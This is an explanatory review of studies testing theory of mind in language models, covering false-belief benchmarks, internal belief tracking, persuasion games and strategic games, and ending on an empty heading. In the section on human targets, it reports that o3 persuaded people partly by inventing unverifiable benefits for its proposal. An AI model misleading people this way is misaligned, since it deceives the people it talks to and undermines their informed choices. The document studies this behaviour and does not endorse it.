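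Hu and colleagues expect the problem to grow. As models improve, researchers need harder items to make them fail, and these tend to have more characters, longer stories or unfamiliar physical details. Such items may test memory or general reasoning instead of theory of mind. One solution is to add a control question that makes the same extra demand but doesn't involve beliefs. For the popcorn bag, a researcher could ask whether a camera pointed at the bag would record popcorn. A model that fails this question has trouble reasoning about transparency, while one that passes it but still says that Sam believes the label has a problem more specific to minds.

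Both kinds of error appear in Strachan and colleagues' results on faux pas. In one story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that the curtains in Jill's bedroom are horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. The test question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. GPT-4 did much worse than people, nearly always because it answered that the story didn't give enough information. When the researchers asked which was *more likely*, it was right every time, so it could make the inference but had been too cautious. The open model LLaMA2-70B did better than people. But the correct answer is always that the speaker did not know, so a model that attributes ignorance to everyone gets full marks. When the researchers varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, they found that LLaMA2's advantage was illusory.

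### Scores from 2025 and 2026

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 192 short passages about a moved object. The object's owner was present for the move in half of the passages and away in the other half. Each passage ended with an unfinished sentence, such as "John thinks the book is in the". The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the two possible places and counted the more likely one as its answer.

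The best models were right 74.5% of the time, and the average was 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Of the 613 people who each completed one passage, 82.7% were right. Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the owner had seen the move. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. Trott and colleagues left out the leading closed models, which they think might score higher, so their results set no upper limit on what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

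Their study also found that people and models share a bias. Both were more likely to choose the object's original place when the last sentence said "John thinks the book is in" than when it said "John looks for the book in". This made a wrong answer more likely in the passages where John had seen the move. People often say "thinks" when they mean that someone is mistaken, and a model can learn this from text. The effect on people was about as large as on a typical model. But people responded much more strongly than any model to whether John had been in the room, so word associations could explain part of people's performance on this test, but not most of it.

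Newer models often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models, some of them reasoning models and some ordinary ones, on three sets of theory-of-mind questions. The reasoning models were not consistently better and were sometimes worse. Accuracy dropped as responses grew longer. This could be because harder questions produce longer answers, but allowing the models more reasoning also hurt performance. When the researchers removed the multiple-choice options, the reasoning models improved markedly. Gong and colleagues conclude that the models had been matching options to the story instead of working out the answer.

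The models did better on questions about beliefs when the answer options were removed, which is surprising because options usually make a question easier. This suggests that skill at reasoning about mathematics and code doesn't fully carry over to these questions. But because the models improved without the options, their lower scores with them don't show that they couldn't reason about beliefs.

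The table lists some of these results in order of publication, along with two from *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Those two come from Hi-ToM, a set of stories with questions about up to four layers of "she thinks that he thinks".

| Source | Model | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosinski, 2023 | GPT-4 (June 2023) | 40 tasks, all 16 prompts right | 75% |
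| *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, 2024 | GPT-4 | Transparent containers | 20% |
| Lu and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | Hi-ToM | 69% |
| Lu and colleagues, 2025 | DeepSeek-v3 | Hi-ToM | 70% |
| Trott and colleagues, 2026 | Best of 41 open models | Passages about a moved object | 74.5% (people 82.7%) |

The rows don't form a trend, because each study used different questions and scoring. Results can differ widely even on the same set of stories. On ToMi, a collection of Sally-Anne stories, one team reported 93% for GPT-4 in 2023 when the model chose between two answers. Lu and colleagues reported 62% for the later GPT-4o, which had to supply the answer itself.

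### Passing without written reasoning

Lu and colleagues investigated whether a model has to reason explicitly about beliefs to pass such tests. They used two methods to train small open models from the Qwen 2.5 family on 3,200 questions about moved objects. In reinforcement learning, a model wrote out its reasoning and received rewards for using the right format and for answering correctly, whatever the reasoning said. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learned from correct answers alone. The table shows the results on the hardest test questions, which had four layers of belief, while the training questions had at most three.

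| Model size (billions of parameters) | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After training on answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 86% | 88% |
| 3 | 28% | 88% | 93% |
| 7 (version for long texts) | 18% | 95% | 94% |

GPT-4o, a far larger model without this training, scored 46%. Training on answers alone worked about as well as rewarding models that wrote out their reasoning.

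The models' written reasoning also changed in different ways. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88% shorter while its score on Hi-ToM roughly doubled. The largest model kept writing at length and usually tracked who had seen what. To test whether this reasoning was useful, Lu and colleagues removed its conclusion and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 30.5% to 77% with the largest model's reasoning, but only to 56% with the 3-billion-parameter model's.

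Lu and colleagues suspect that a tiny model can answer questions about four layers of belief because the stories, which computer programs generate from templates, contain patterns that the model can exploit. A made-up story illustrates one possible pattern. Ana, Ben, Cy and Dee are in a room with a tangerine in a crate. Ana leaves. Ben moves the tangerine to a drawer and leaves. Cy moves it to a bottle and leaves. Where does Dee think Cy thinks Ben thinks Ana thinks the tangerine is?

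A reader could work through the layers one at a time, or she could find which person named in the question left first and answer with where the tangerine was at that moment. Ana left first, so the answer is the crate. If the question doesn't name Ana, the first of the named people to leave is Ben, and the answer is the drawer. The rule works because nobody in the question can assume that the first person to leave saw what happened afterwards. An extra layer only adds a name to the list, so a model that had learned this rule from three layers would handle four just as easily. The rule also gives the correct answer to the four-layer example that Lu and colleagues print, but they did not test whether their models used it. It would fail in a story where someone secretly watches a move or hears about it later.

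ExploreToM, another set of stories in the study, has a simpler pattern. The correct answer is "yes" for 22% of all its questions and "no" for only 4%, so a model that always answered "yes" would get about 85% of the yes-or-no questions right. Lu and colleagues therefore left these questions out of their training.

These results show that a model can pass the tests without writing out any reasoning about beliefs. It could still be doing such reasoning by keeping track of who saw what in its internal calculations, much as an adult can answer the Sally-Anne question without talking it through. The models also improved on stories from collections they had not trained on, but nearly all of these stories were about people, rooms and moved objects. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about small models.

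### From stating a belief to using it

A model may be able to say what someone believes and still not take it into account when choosing what to do. *How Far Are Large Language Models from Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (Zhou, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) tested this by changing the question at the end of ToMi stories. In one story, Owen leaves a suit in a cupboard and Nathan moves it to a basket while Owen is away. Both men plan to use the suit soon. The new question is which man the model would help by telling him where the suit is, rather than where Owen will look. Owen needs the information because he still thinks the suit is in the cupboard.

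GPT-4 correctly answered 93% of questions about where someone would look but only 50% of questions about whom to help. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 74% on the first kind of question to 15% on the second. Guessing would have scored 26%, so something in the stories must have been leading it to a wrong answer. People found the task easy, and at least 19 out of 20 agreed on the answer to more than 90% of the items, although this measures agreement and isn't directly comparable with a model's accuracy.

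When the researchers added a hint that Owen would look in the cupboard, the models did much better. Their main difficulty was identifying Owen's belief as relevant when nobody had asked about it. Prompting GPT-4 to predict what might happen next, and then consider which action would help, raised its score from 50% to 71%. GPT-4 could make the inference but often didn't use it, like people who ignore a belief until a question draws their attention to it. These scores are from 2023, and later models may no longer have this difficulty.

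Yuling Gu and her colleagues looked for a similar gap in *SimpleToM* (2024), using very short stories. In one, a woman in a supermarket picks up a can of crisps that has gone mouldy inside and walks to the till. Models could usually say that she did not know about the mould, but they were worse at predicting that she would pay for the can, and worse still at judging whether paying was reasonable.

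A gap of this kind shows that a correct answer about a belief doesn't guarantee correct behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the model never represented the belief, because choosing an action also requires other things, such as knowing what people normally do in a supermarket.

### What researchers find inside the models

A model turns each story into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it answers. Researchers can train a simple program, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether a character's belief is true or false. Hu and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Jamali and colleagues found this information in several models, using stories designed for experiments that record single neurons in people.

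A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it to answer. The probe may also have picked up something simpler. Someone usually leaves the room in false-belief stories, so a probe could distinguish them from true-belief stories by detecting that someone left. Researchers can reduce this problem by including stories where someone leaves but nothing moves.

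To find out what information a model uses to answer a question, researchers have to change its activations and see whether its answers change. Nikhil Prakash and colleagues did this in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025). They wrote simple stories in which two characters each do something to an object and may or may not see each other, then copied activations from the model's processing of one story into its processing of another. The model linked each character to an object and its state, and retrieved that link when asked what the character believed. If one character was described as able to see the other, the model formed a separate marker, which it used to update the first character's beliefs with what the second had done.

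The experimenters could change the model's answers by altering its record of who had seen what, which is better evidence of belief tracking than any score on a written test. But the stories were short and uniform, and the model might do something different with longer or less predictable ones. The mechanism may also track only what Apperly and Butterfill call registrations, which are simpler than beliefs.

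Hu and colleagues caution that researchers who look inside a model still need to define theory of mind, because they have to decide what to look for. They suggest starting with the beliefs, desires and goals in models of inverse planning. For the transparent bag, a researcher could copy in the activations that record whether Sam can see through the plastic. If the model tracks her perception, its answer about her belief should switch between "chocolate" and "popcorn", while its answer about what the bag holds should stay the same.

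## What live interaction shows about people and language models

A story about Sam and her popcorn bag contains all the information a reader needs to work out what she believes. In a conversation, people often have to gather that information themselves. A woman who wants to swap shifts with a colleague may ask about his weekend before deciding whether to mention the extra pay or the free Monday. She is using planning theory of mind, which means choosing actions that will change someone's mental states, based on a causal understanding of those states.

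*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduced a game called MindGames to compare people and language models on this ability. (This is Jared Moore, not the Moore who compared mindreading to counting.) The team's 2026 paper, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, added a newer model and human conversation partners.

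The later paper distinguishes two kinds of theory of mind. Someone with an *associative* theory of mind has learned which behaviour goes with which signs of a mental state, for instance that people look for a thing where they last saw it. Someone with a *causal* theory of mind understands that beliefs and desires produce behaviour, so they can work out what a person would do if one of that person's beliefs changed.

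### The persuasion game

One player, the persuader, tries to get another, the target, to choose one of three policy proposals. In one scenario the proposals are about AI, and each may raise, lower or leave unchanged the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target starts out knowing only five.

In the first experiment, the target was a computer program called the rational bot. It gives a proposal one point for each effect that matches its preferences, subtracts one for each effect that conflicts with them, and counts unknown effects as zero. It chooses the proposal with the most points and keeps its earlier choice if there is a tie. It treats whatever the persuader tells it about the proposals as true. It answers questions about its information and preferences, but gives no information unless asked.

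The table fills in an example from the study with some invented effects. The bot likes safety, speed and trust, and the persuader wants it to choose A.

| Proposal | What the bot knows at first | What it doesn't know | Points at first | Points after two helpful facts | Points if it knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No effect on safety or trust | Raises speed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | No effect on safety | Raises speed and trust | 0 | 0 | 2 |
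| C | Raises trust, no effect on speed | Lowers safety | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The persuader has to mention that A raises speed and C lowers safety, and keep quiet about B. If she tells the bot everything, it chooses B. In every game, the target lacks four facts, and the persuader must disclose two and withhold the other two.

In the *revealed* version, the persuader can see what the target knows and values, so she can win with a single message. In the *hidden* version, she has to ask about both, decide when she has learned enough, and predict how each fact would change the target's choice.

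A persuader who disclosed facts at random would rarely win. Suppose she picks six of the nine, possibly repeating herself, and wins if both helpful facts come up and neither harmful one does. Her chance is:

(7/9)⁶ × [1 − 2(6/7)⁶ + (5/7)⁶] = 0.221 × 0.340 ≈ 0.075

The first factor is the chance that all six picks avoid the two harmful facts. The bracket is the chance that picks from the remaining seven facts then include both helpful ones. It subtracts the chance of missing each helpful fact and adds back the chance of missing both, which the subtraction counted twice. A random persuader does best with six picks, which give her a 7.5% chance of success.

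A simple rule could do much better than 7.5%. In the example, a persuader could ask the bot which proposal it prefers, tell it every effect of that proposal and of her own, and never mention the third. She would win without learning what the bot values. The rule would fail in any game where one of those effects would hurt her case, but a player who scores above 7.5% may still be using something like it.

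### People and models against the bot

Moore and colleagues first tested 124 people and several models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview. In the hidden version, people won 29% of their games, 11 percentage points more than o1-preview. In the revealed version, o1-preview won 78% and people won 22%.

The later paper compares the same people's games with those of o3, a newer reasoning model from OpenAI, and then reports two experiments with human targets. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

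| Target | Target's mental states | People | o3 | Statistically reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 29% | 6% | Yes |
| Rational bot | Revealed | 22% | 65% | Yes |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 34% | 51% | No |
| Person with assigned values | Revealed | 35% | 66% | Yes |
| Person with their own preferences | Hidden | 37% | 43% | No |
| Person with their own preferences | Revealed | 54% | 94% | Yes |

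When the bot's mental states were hidden, o3 did no better than chance. On average, people asked the bot 6.1 questions per game about what it knew or wanted and disclosed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 such questions and disclosed 5.3 facts. In one game, o3 opened by praising a proposal for speeding up AI development and raising public trust. It did not ask how the bot felt about these until its fourth message, and the bot disliked both. o3 then argued that faster progress would bring regulation sooner. This could not sway the bot, because the bot is a program that only adds up points.

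People, however, did no better when the bot's knowledge and values were shown on screen, so finding these out can't have been their main difficulty. A persuader may have to track 17 pieces of information, and some people never won while others won every game. Their 29% is therefore a poor measure of how well people understand one another. The comparison is more informative about o3, which could clearly work out what to disclose once it had the information.

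Moore and colleagues also changed the hidden version to see what would help the models, and ran 20 games for each change. Telling o1-preview that it might want to ask about the target's preferences made little difference. Showing it an example of a successful game raised its success rate from 20% to 60%. When it had to choose on each turn between asking a question and disclosing a fact, it won 80% of its games. Models that don't reason at length also asked more questions after these changes, but they didn't win more often.

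The researchers concluded that language models lack planning theory of mind, but their variations support a narrower conclusion, that o1-preview could use the target's answers but seldom sought them. The example game may have given it a script to copy, but a choice between asking and telling would not, because the model still has to decide what to ask, when to stop and which facts to withhold. o1-preview could do more than it did unprompted, like the low-scoring teachers who improved after marking what their student didn't know.

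### When the target is a person

In the second experiment, people replaced the bot as targets. The researchers told them what to value and offered a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. In the third, targets had their own preferences, which the researchers estimated from a survey. Persuaders could try to change those preferences.

People no longer had an advantage over o3 in the hidden version, but neither of o3's leads there was statistically reliable. When the persuader could see the target's mental states, o3 led in both experiments. In the experiment that used targets' own preferences, its lead narrowly missed the usual significance threshold after the researchers corrected for the number of tests (p = 0.051).

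Both kinds of persuader also changed how they played. The table shows averages per game in the hidden version.

| Target | Questions asked by people | Facts disclosed by people | Questions asked by o3 | Facts disclosed by o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6.1 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Person with assigned values | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| Person with their own preferences | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 5.1 |

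People who had questioned the bot closely hardly questioned other people. They may have been saving effort, as the cost-benefit account predicts, or they may have found questions of little use because human targets often said what they wanted without being asked. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether planning theory of mind took too much effort or just wasn't needed. People didn't always save effort, though, since they asked the bot 3.4 questions per game even when the answers were already on their screens.

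The researchers worked out what the bot would have chosen after each conversation to find out whether persuaders had won by disclosing the right facts. In the hidden version with assigned values, people's disclosures would have persuaded the bot in only 2% of games, the same rate as o3's. Nearly all their success with human targets must have come from something other than disclosing the right facts.

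Part of the explanation is that human targets were more accommodating. When two proposals were equally good for the target, the bot kept its first choice, but a person could switch to please the persuader without losing anything. Targets with assigned values rarely ended up worse off by being accommodating. They made the same choice as the bot would have in 61% of games, a different but equally good one in 20% and a better one in 19%.

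When targets had their own preferences, a persuader could also change what they cared about or add details that made a proposal more appealing. The game specified only whether each proposal would raise, lower or leave unchanged things such as marine health and coastal incomes. But o3 told one target that its proposal would build artificial reefs and pay 2% of revenue from power sales to local towns. The target could not check this, and a persuader can invent a benefit that most people would like without knowing much about the target's beliefs.

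The supplementary analysis in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* doesn't support the paper's suggestion that o3 may also have persuaded people by flooding them with information. The number of facts that persuaders disclosed did not predict whether they succeeded. With assigned values, longer messages were associated with less success, and o3 kept its advantage after the analysis controlled for both the number of facts and message length.

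The researchers expect people to outperform o3 when a target thinks carefully about each argument, because a careful target should respond to facts chosen for her. They have not tested this, and the difference would not show with a target who merely wants to be agreeable.

### How far the persuasion results can be trusted

The researchers excluded games with human targets if the target's first choice, before any conversation, was not the best one by the target's values. This removed 182 of the 366 completed games in which targets had assigned values and 224 of the 370 in which they used their own preferences. In the last experiment, o3's scores are based on only 23 hidden and 18 revealed games.

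Restoring the excluded games to the analysis makes o3's lead over people reliable even in the hidden version with targets' own preferences. But showing o3 what the target knows and wants then no longer reliably improves its performance.

The 7.5% baseline is also less informative when the targets are human, because it is the success rate of a persuader who tells the bot random facts. A person who ignored the conversation and picked a proposal at random would choose the persuader's a third of the time, about as often as human persuaders succeeded with assigned values. Targets did not seem to choose at random, since their choices were never worse than the bot's, but a persuader could still score well above 7.5% with little influence on the target.

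The bot is also an unusual conversation partner because it answers only direct questions. People normally volunteer what is relevant, and o3 learned from text in which they do, so it may have failed partly because it did not adjust to the bot. The bot also relied on another language model, GPT-4o, to recognise questions and disclosures. When a person checked 74 messages, GPT-4o had missed 8 of the 34 that disclosed a fact, so the bot may sometimes have ignored what it was told.

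Finally, o3 dates from April 2025, and its score is weak evidence about models released since then.

### Changing beliefs without talking

The closest later test of newer models uses action instead of conversation. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked six models and 40 people to give characters in a simulated building particular beliefs by moving characters and objects around. To make Sally wrongly believe that the marble is in the basket, a player could let her see it there, send her out of the room and then move it. Some tasks involved beliefs about other characters' beliefs, and some combined up to three goals.

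GPT-5 completed about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only model to outperform people. Its success depended more on the story's setting, such as a hotel or a hospital, than people's did.

Slater and colleagues also turned every task into a story with questions about the same beliefs. On tasks that involved false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all the questions correctly 84% of the time but achieved the goals by acting only 34% of the time. The figures were 81% and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 77% and 80% for GPT-5. The three models would look similar on a question-and-answer test, although GPT-5 was more than twice as successful as Gemini 2.5 Pro at acting on the same kind of knowledge.

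GPT-5's result shows that a language model can plan to change beliefs, but not that it could have won the hidden version of MindGames. The characters go wherever the player sends them and know only what the player lets them see, so the player has nothing to ask them. Planning doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because a player could mislead Sally just by using the "last saw" rule in reverse. Slater and colleagues say their results don't show whether GPT-5 and people use similar processes.

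### Learning from an opponent's moves

In a repeated game, a player can learn about her opponent from each move without asking anything, but she still has to act on what she learns. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict another player's behaviour literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to it functional theory of mind. A model might correctly predict that its opponent will play rock again and still fail to play paper. Riemer and colleagues found that many open models were good at predicting but struggled to adapt, even to partners who followed very simple rules.

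Newer models do better. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 251 people with 2,099 runs of language models in two games. In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does better by working if the employer inspects and by shirking if not. People and models played the employee for 150 rounds against an algorithm that tracked their choices and tried to anticipate them.

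Sohail and colleagues fitted three learning strategies to the choices:

- *Reinforcement learning* repeats whatever has paid off and takes no account of the employer.
- *Fictitious play* estimates from the employer's past moves how likely he is to inspect.
- *Influence play* also allows for how the employer will react to the player's own moves.

Influence play updates the player's estimate of the probability that the employer won't inspect:

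new estimate = old estimate + η × (what the employer did − old estimate) + κ × (what the player did − what the employer expected)

Here "what the employer did" is 1 if he didn't inspect and 0 if he did, and "what the player did" is 1 if she worked and 0 if she shirked. The parameters η and κ measure how strongly she responds to each kind of surprise. Suppose her estimate is 0.5, η is 0.3 and κ is 0.1. The employer doesn't inspect, and she shirks when he thought there was a 40% chance she would work. Her new estimate is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.61. The last term lowers it from 0.65 because she expects him to become a little more suspicious after seeing her shirk. If κ is 0, the strategy is the same as fictitious play.

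In some runs, the researchers asked a model to predict the employer's move before choosing its own. They did not do this with GPT-5, which already reasons before it answers. The table shows average points per round and the best-fitting strategy.

| Player | Points without a prediction | Best-fitting strategy | Points with a prediction | Best-fitting strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | Influence play | – | – |
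| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Influence play | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | Reinforcement learning | 27.8 | Influence play |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | Reinforcement learning | 25.1 | Fictitious play |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | None of the three | 22.4 | Influence play |

GPT-5 did about as well as people, and so did GPT-4.1 when it predicted the employer's moves first. All three older models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini) earned much more when they predicted first, but not necessarily because they understood the employer better. GPT-4.1 predicted his moves better than chance, DeepSeek did no better than chance, and Gemini did worse.

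A simpler explanation is that making predictions led GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek to vary their choices. Without predictions, both shirked in more than 95% of rounds, which made them easy for the employer to catch. Varying their choices would by itself have made them harder to exploit. DeepSeek earned 25.1 points even though its predictions were no better than chance, and people earned only slightly more, at 27.3.

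The other game was rock-paper-scissors, played against three algorithms that differed in recursive depth. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three. As the opponent became more sophisticated, GPT-5's score rose, people's scores fell slightly and DeepSeek's fell a lot. Asking DeepSeek for a prediction made its decline less steep but did not raise its overall score.

Sohail and colleagues used another model to estimate how deeply each player thought the opponent was reasoning in each round. By this measure, GPT-5 stayed one level ahead of all three opponents, while people clearly did so only against the simplest. But the analysis excluded the 45% of rounds in which the player seemed to have no dominant belief. Players who chose the right depth more often did not reliably score higher, which is surprising if depth explains GPT-5's success.

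*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with 411 people in 300-round games against 15 kinds of bot. The strongest models, including GPT 5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, won more often than people, which supports the earlier result about who wins. Some of the bots followed a rule, such as usually playing whatever would beat the opponent's last move. A player can exploit such a rule by noticing the pattern, without attributing beliefs to the bot.

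The contest in Sohail and colleagues' study was also uneven. Models had a written record of the last ten rounds, whereas people had to remember them and choose within three or four seconds. GPT-5, which had no time limit, did lead in rock-paper-scissors, but better access to the record may explain part of that lead. The 2,099 runs were near-identical copies of a few models, so they are not equivalent to 2,099 people.

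### Why the studies seem to disagree

People beat o3 in the hidden version of MindGames, whereas GPT-5 matched or beat people in the two games. This may simply be because GPT-5 is the better model. These studies can't rule that out, because none of them tested o3 at rock-paper-scissors or GPT-5 at persuading the rational bot.

The tasks also differ in how a player gets information. In rock-paper-scissors, the player sees the opponent's moves without asking, while a persuader has to ask about the bot's values to learn them. The revealed version of MindGames is closer to the games in this respect, and o3 beat people by 43 percentage points in that version. The studies are more consistent than they first appear, because in all of them a strong model did well when it already had the information it needed. The failures occurred when o1-preview and o3 had to recognise that they lacked information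 and seek it out.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by hiding the record of past moves in rock-paper-scissors and letting players request it for a small penalty. If GPT-5 rarely requested the record and its scores fell towards people's, the difficulty would be in seeking information, and newer models would share it. If GPT-5 requested the record when it was worth having, as people did in the treasure game with the wizards, o3's failure would look more like a limitation of an older model.

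### From fitted choices to inner process

Sohail and colleagues describe the well-fitting strategies as signatures of mentalizing. A fitted strategy is more informative than a score because it must account for the order of a player's choices, not just her total points. But if only a few strategies were compared, even the best of them may fit poorly.

As a check, the researchers had each winning strategy play the inspection game and compared the results with the real choices. Influence play came close to matching how often people worked, how often they switched and how much they earned. For DeepSeek without predictions, the winning strategy worked in 66% of rounds, whereas DeepSeek had worked in 1%. Influence play matched GPT-5's earnings but switched in 43% of rounds, while GPT-5 had switched in 53%.

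Even a perfect fit would not show that a player, whether a person or GPT-5, was thinking about the employer's expectations. A player who had only noticed that the employer inspects more often after she shirks would make much the same choices as an influence player.

A rule change could distinguish a player who reasons about the employer's expectations from one who has only learned the pattern. Halfway through, the experimenters could announce that the employer will no longer see what the employee does. The first player should immediately stop allowing for the employer's reactions, because he can't react to moves he doesn't see, while the second should carry on until the pattern stops working. Adjusting at once would show the causal understanding that the MindGames researchers were looking for, without the player having to persuade anyone.

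Wang and colleagues used an AI system to write short programs that predict the moves of people and of models, but they caution that these programs may not correspond to what causes the behaviour. The results from rock-paper-scissors give good reason for that caution. In Sohail and colleagues' comparison, the same strategy best described both people and DeepSeek, although DeepSeek scored far worse, while a different strategy best described GPT-5.

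## How human heuristics should change the reading of machine results

Researchers who test a machine for theory of mind usually compare it with people, but people don't always solve such tests by reasoning about minds. Some players in the teaching game chose links by the size of the numbers, and about seven in ten adults in the director task reached at least once for an object the director had never seen. A machine that does as well as such a group has therefore matched a mixture of reasoning and shortcuts.

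### What a success shows

A correct answer is evidence of reasoning only if it is more likely with reasoning than without it. Suppose that on some task, reasoning about beliefs gives the right answer 95% of the time, and so does a heuristic. Then even a thousand correct answers wouldn't help us tell which one a machine used. If the heuristic is right only half the time, each correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of reasoning by 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9.

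A machine that succeeds at a task people do by heuristic has shown social competence, meaning that it handles situations of that kind well. Success at such a task doesn't show mental-state reasoning in either machines or people.

*Chimpanzee minds* applies similar logic to apes. It proposes that the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees could already recognise patterns in behaviour, and that humans later added a second way of representing those patterns, in terms of mental states. If so, the two species behave alike in many ways, but only humans also explain the behaviour by what others think. Observers could not tell from the shared behaviour alone which species can do this.

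Van der Meulen and colleagues describe a program that plays Coloured Trails, a negotiation game in which theory of mind is known to help. The program learned statistical patterns from records of human games, and it did about as well as an earlier model that explicitly represented the other player's mind. It may also have learned to track something like beliefs, since many of the people it learned from were presumably thinking about their opponents, but its results don't show whether it did.

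A large American research programme ran into the same difficulty. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, by Nikolos Gurney, describes how the defence research agency DARPA set out to build AI coaches with something like theory of mind for search-and-rescue teams. The teams could excel at the experimental tasks without much social interaction, so the coaches had little need for theory of mind. The coaches still made useful contributions, but those contributions are almost no evidence about theory of mind.

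### What a shortcut shows

Shapira and her colleagues found that shallow heuristics could explain language models' successes, and counted this against the models. The finding is evidence against the claim that the models reasoned about beliefs on those items, but it doesn't show that the models were unlike people, who also use shallow heuristics. Showing a difference would require checking how people handled the same stories.

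It matters which heuristics a machine uses, because a machine is unlike people if it relies on cues that people ignore. People and language models both lean towards an object's original place when a sentence says that John "thinks" it is somewhere, so that bias, if anything, makes the models look more like people. But GPT-3.5 changed its answer about what Sam believes because of an extra space in the text, which no reader would do.

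A machine also differs from people if it keeps using a shortcut where they would abandon it. The man on his way to the window stopped to think once the request no longer made sense. A machine that opened the window without detecting anything odd would be using the same script, but would lack his ability to tell when the script had stopped working.

### What a failure shows

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) distinguish performance, which is how well a system does on a task, from competence, which is its capacity to do well under ideal conditions. They observe that psychologists use this distinction to explain both why a person without an ability may pass a test and why a person with it may fail. But with language models, researchers use it almost entirely to explain away successes.

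In one example, language models did well on analogies between strings of letters until researchers shuffled the alphabet. The researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which language models do badly without a tool. People have to keep track of positions too, but they find this easy because they can look back at the alphabet.

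The transparent popcorn bag may be a similar case. According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, many errors on such items disappear when the story spells out what transparency implies. A model that doesn't infer that Sam can see the popcorn has misunderstood the scene, so its wrong answer is poor evidence about whether it can represent her belief.

A failure on a contrived item therefore shows that a machine lacks a capacity only if the machine understood the item and people pass it. Adults have theory of mind, so if many of them get an item wrong, the item must also require something else, and a machine may have failed for the same reason they did. The models' failure on the story with the telephone call, which people passed, is therefore stronger evidence of a missing capacity than their failure on the story with transparent containers.

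Even these two conditions aren't enough if the people had more help than the models. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat language models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When another researcher put a few examples into the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people saw.

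### One average, several strategies

An invented version of the teaching game shows how misleading an average can be. Each item offers the teacher two links whose ends add up to the same number of points. The student already knows one of them, so only the other would help her. A teacher who goes by the points has to guess and is right 50% of the time. A teacher who works out what the student knows is right 95% of the time. If 60% of people go by the points and 40% reason, the human average is:

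0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 95% = 68%

On a test of 20 items, people who go by the points average 10 correct answers and people who reason average 19. A machine that scores 68% is "at human level" but resembles neither group. Only about 8% of all these people would get between 13 and 15 items right, while a machine with a 68% chance on every item would do so about half the time.

The machine might have reached 68% by reasoning on some items and guessing on the rest, or by getting 95% on small networks and 41% on large ones. It might even have a good general method that something else disrupts. Millière and Rathkopf describe neural networks that had learned a general method for a kind of addition but still made mistakes, because answers they had memorised earlier interfered with it. The mistakes stopped only when further training removed the memorised answers. Machines that reached 68% in these different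 ways would perform very differently on new items, but the average score would not show this.

Individual scores are much more informative. Suppose a player gets 19 of the 20 items right. The probability of that score is:

- for someone who reasons, 20 × 0.95¹⁹ × 0.05 ≈ 0.38
- for someone who guesses, 20 × 0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.000019

The reasoner is about 20,000 times more likely than the guesser to get this score. For a score of 14, which is close to the human average, the guesser is about 125 times more likely. Researchers who publish only the average leave out this information.

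The ratio of 20,000 compares only two explanations. It doesn't account for the possibility that the machine saw the answers during training, in which case it would also get 19 right. The odds that the machine reasons also depend on how likely that seemed before the test. Someone who thought the odds were 1,000 to 1 against should now think they are about 20 to 1 in favour.

Researchers can learn even more by sorting the items by kind. The table is based on the assumption that anyone following a strategy slips on one item in twenty.

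| Strategy | Items where the heuristic gives the right answer | Items where it gives no answer | Items where it gives the wrong answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what the student knows | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Going by the points | 95% | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| Guessing throughout | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A player who goes by the points has the same average score as one who has not understood the game, but their scores differ in the separate columns. Items where the heuristic gives the wrong answer are especially useful, because a reasoner is 19 times as likely to answer each one correctly as someone who goes by the points. Four correct answers in a row on these items favour reasoning over going by the points by about 130,000 to 1. They favour reasoning over guessing by only 13 to 1, so a test still needs enough items to rule out luck.

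### Three standards for theory of mind in a machine

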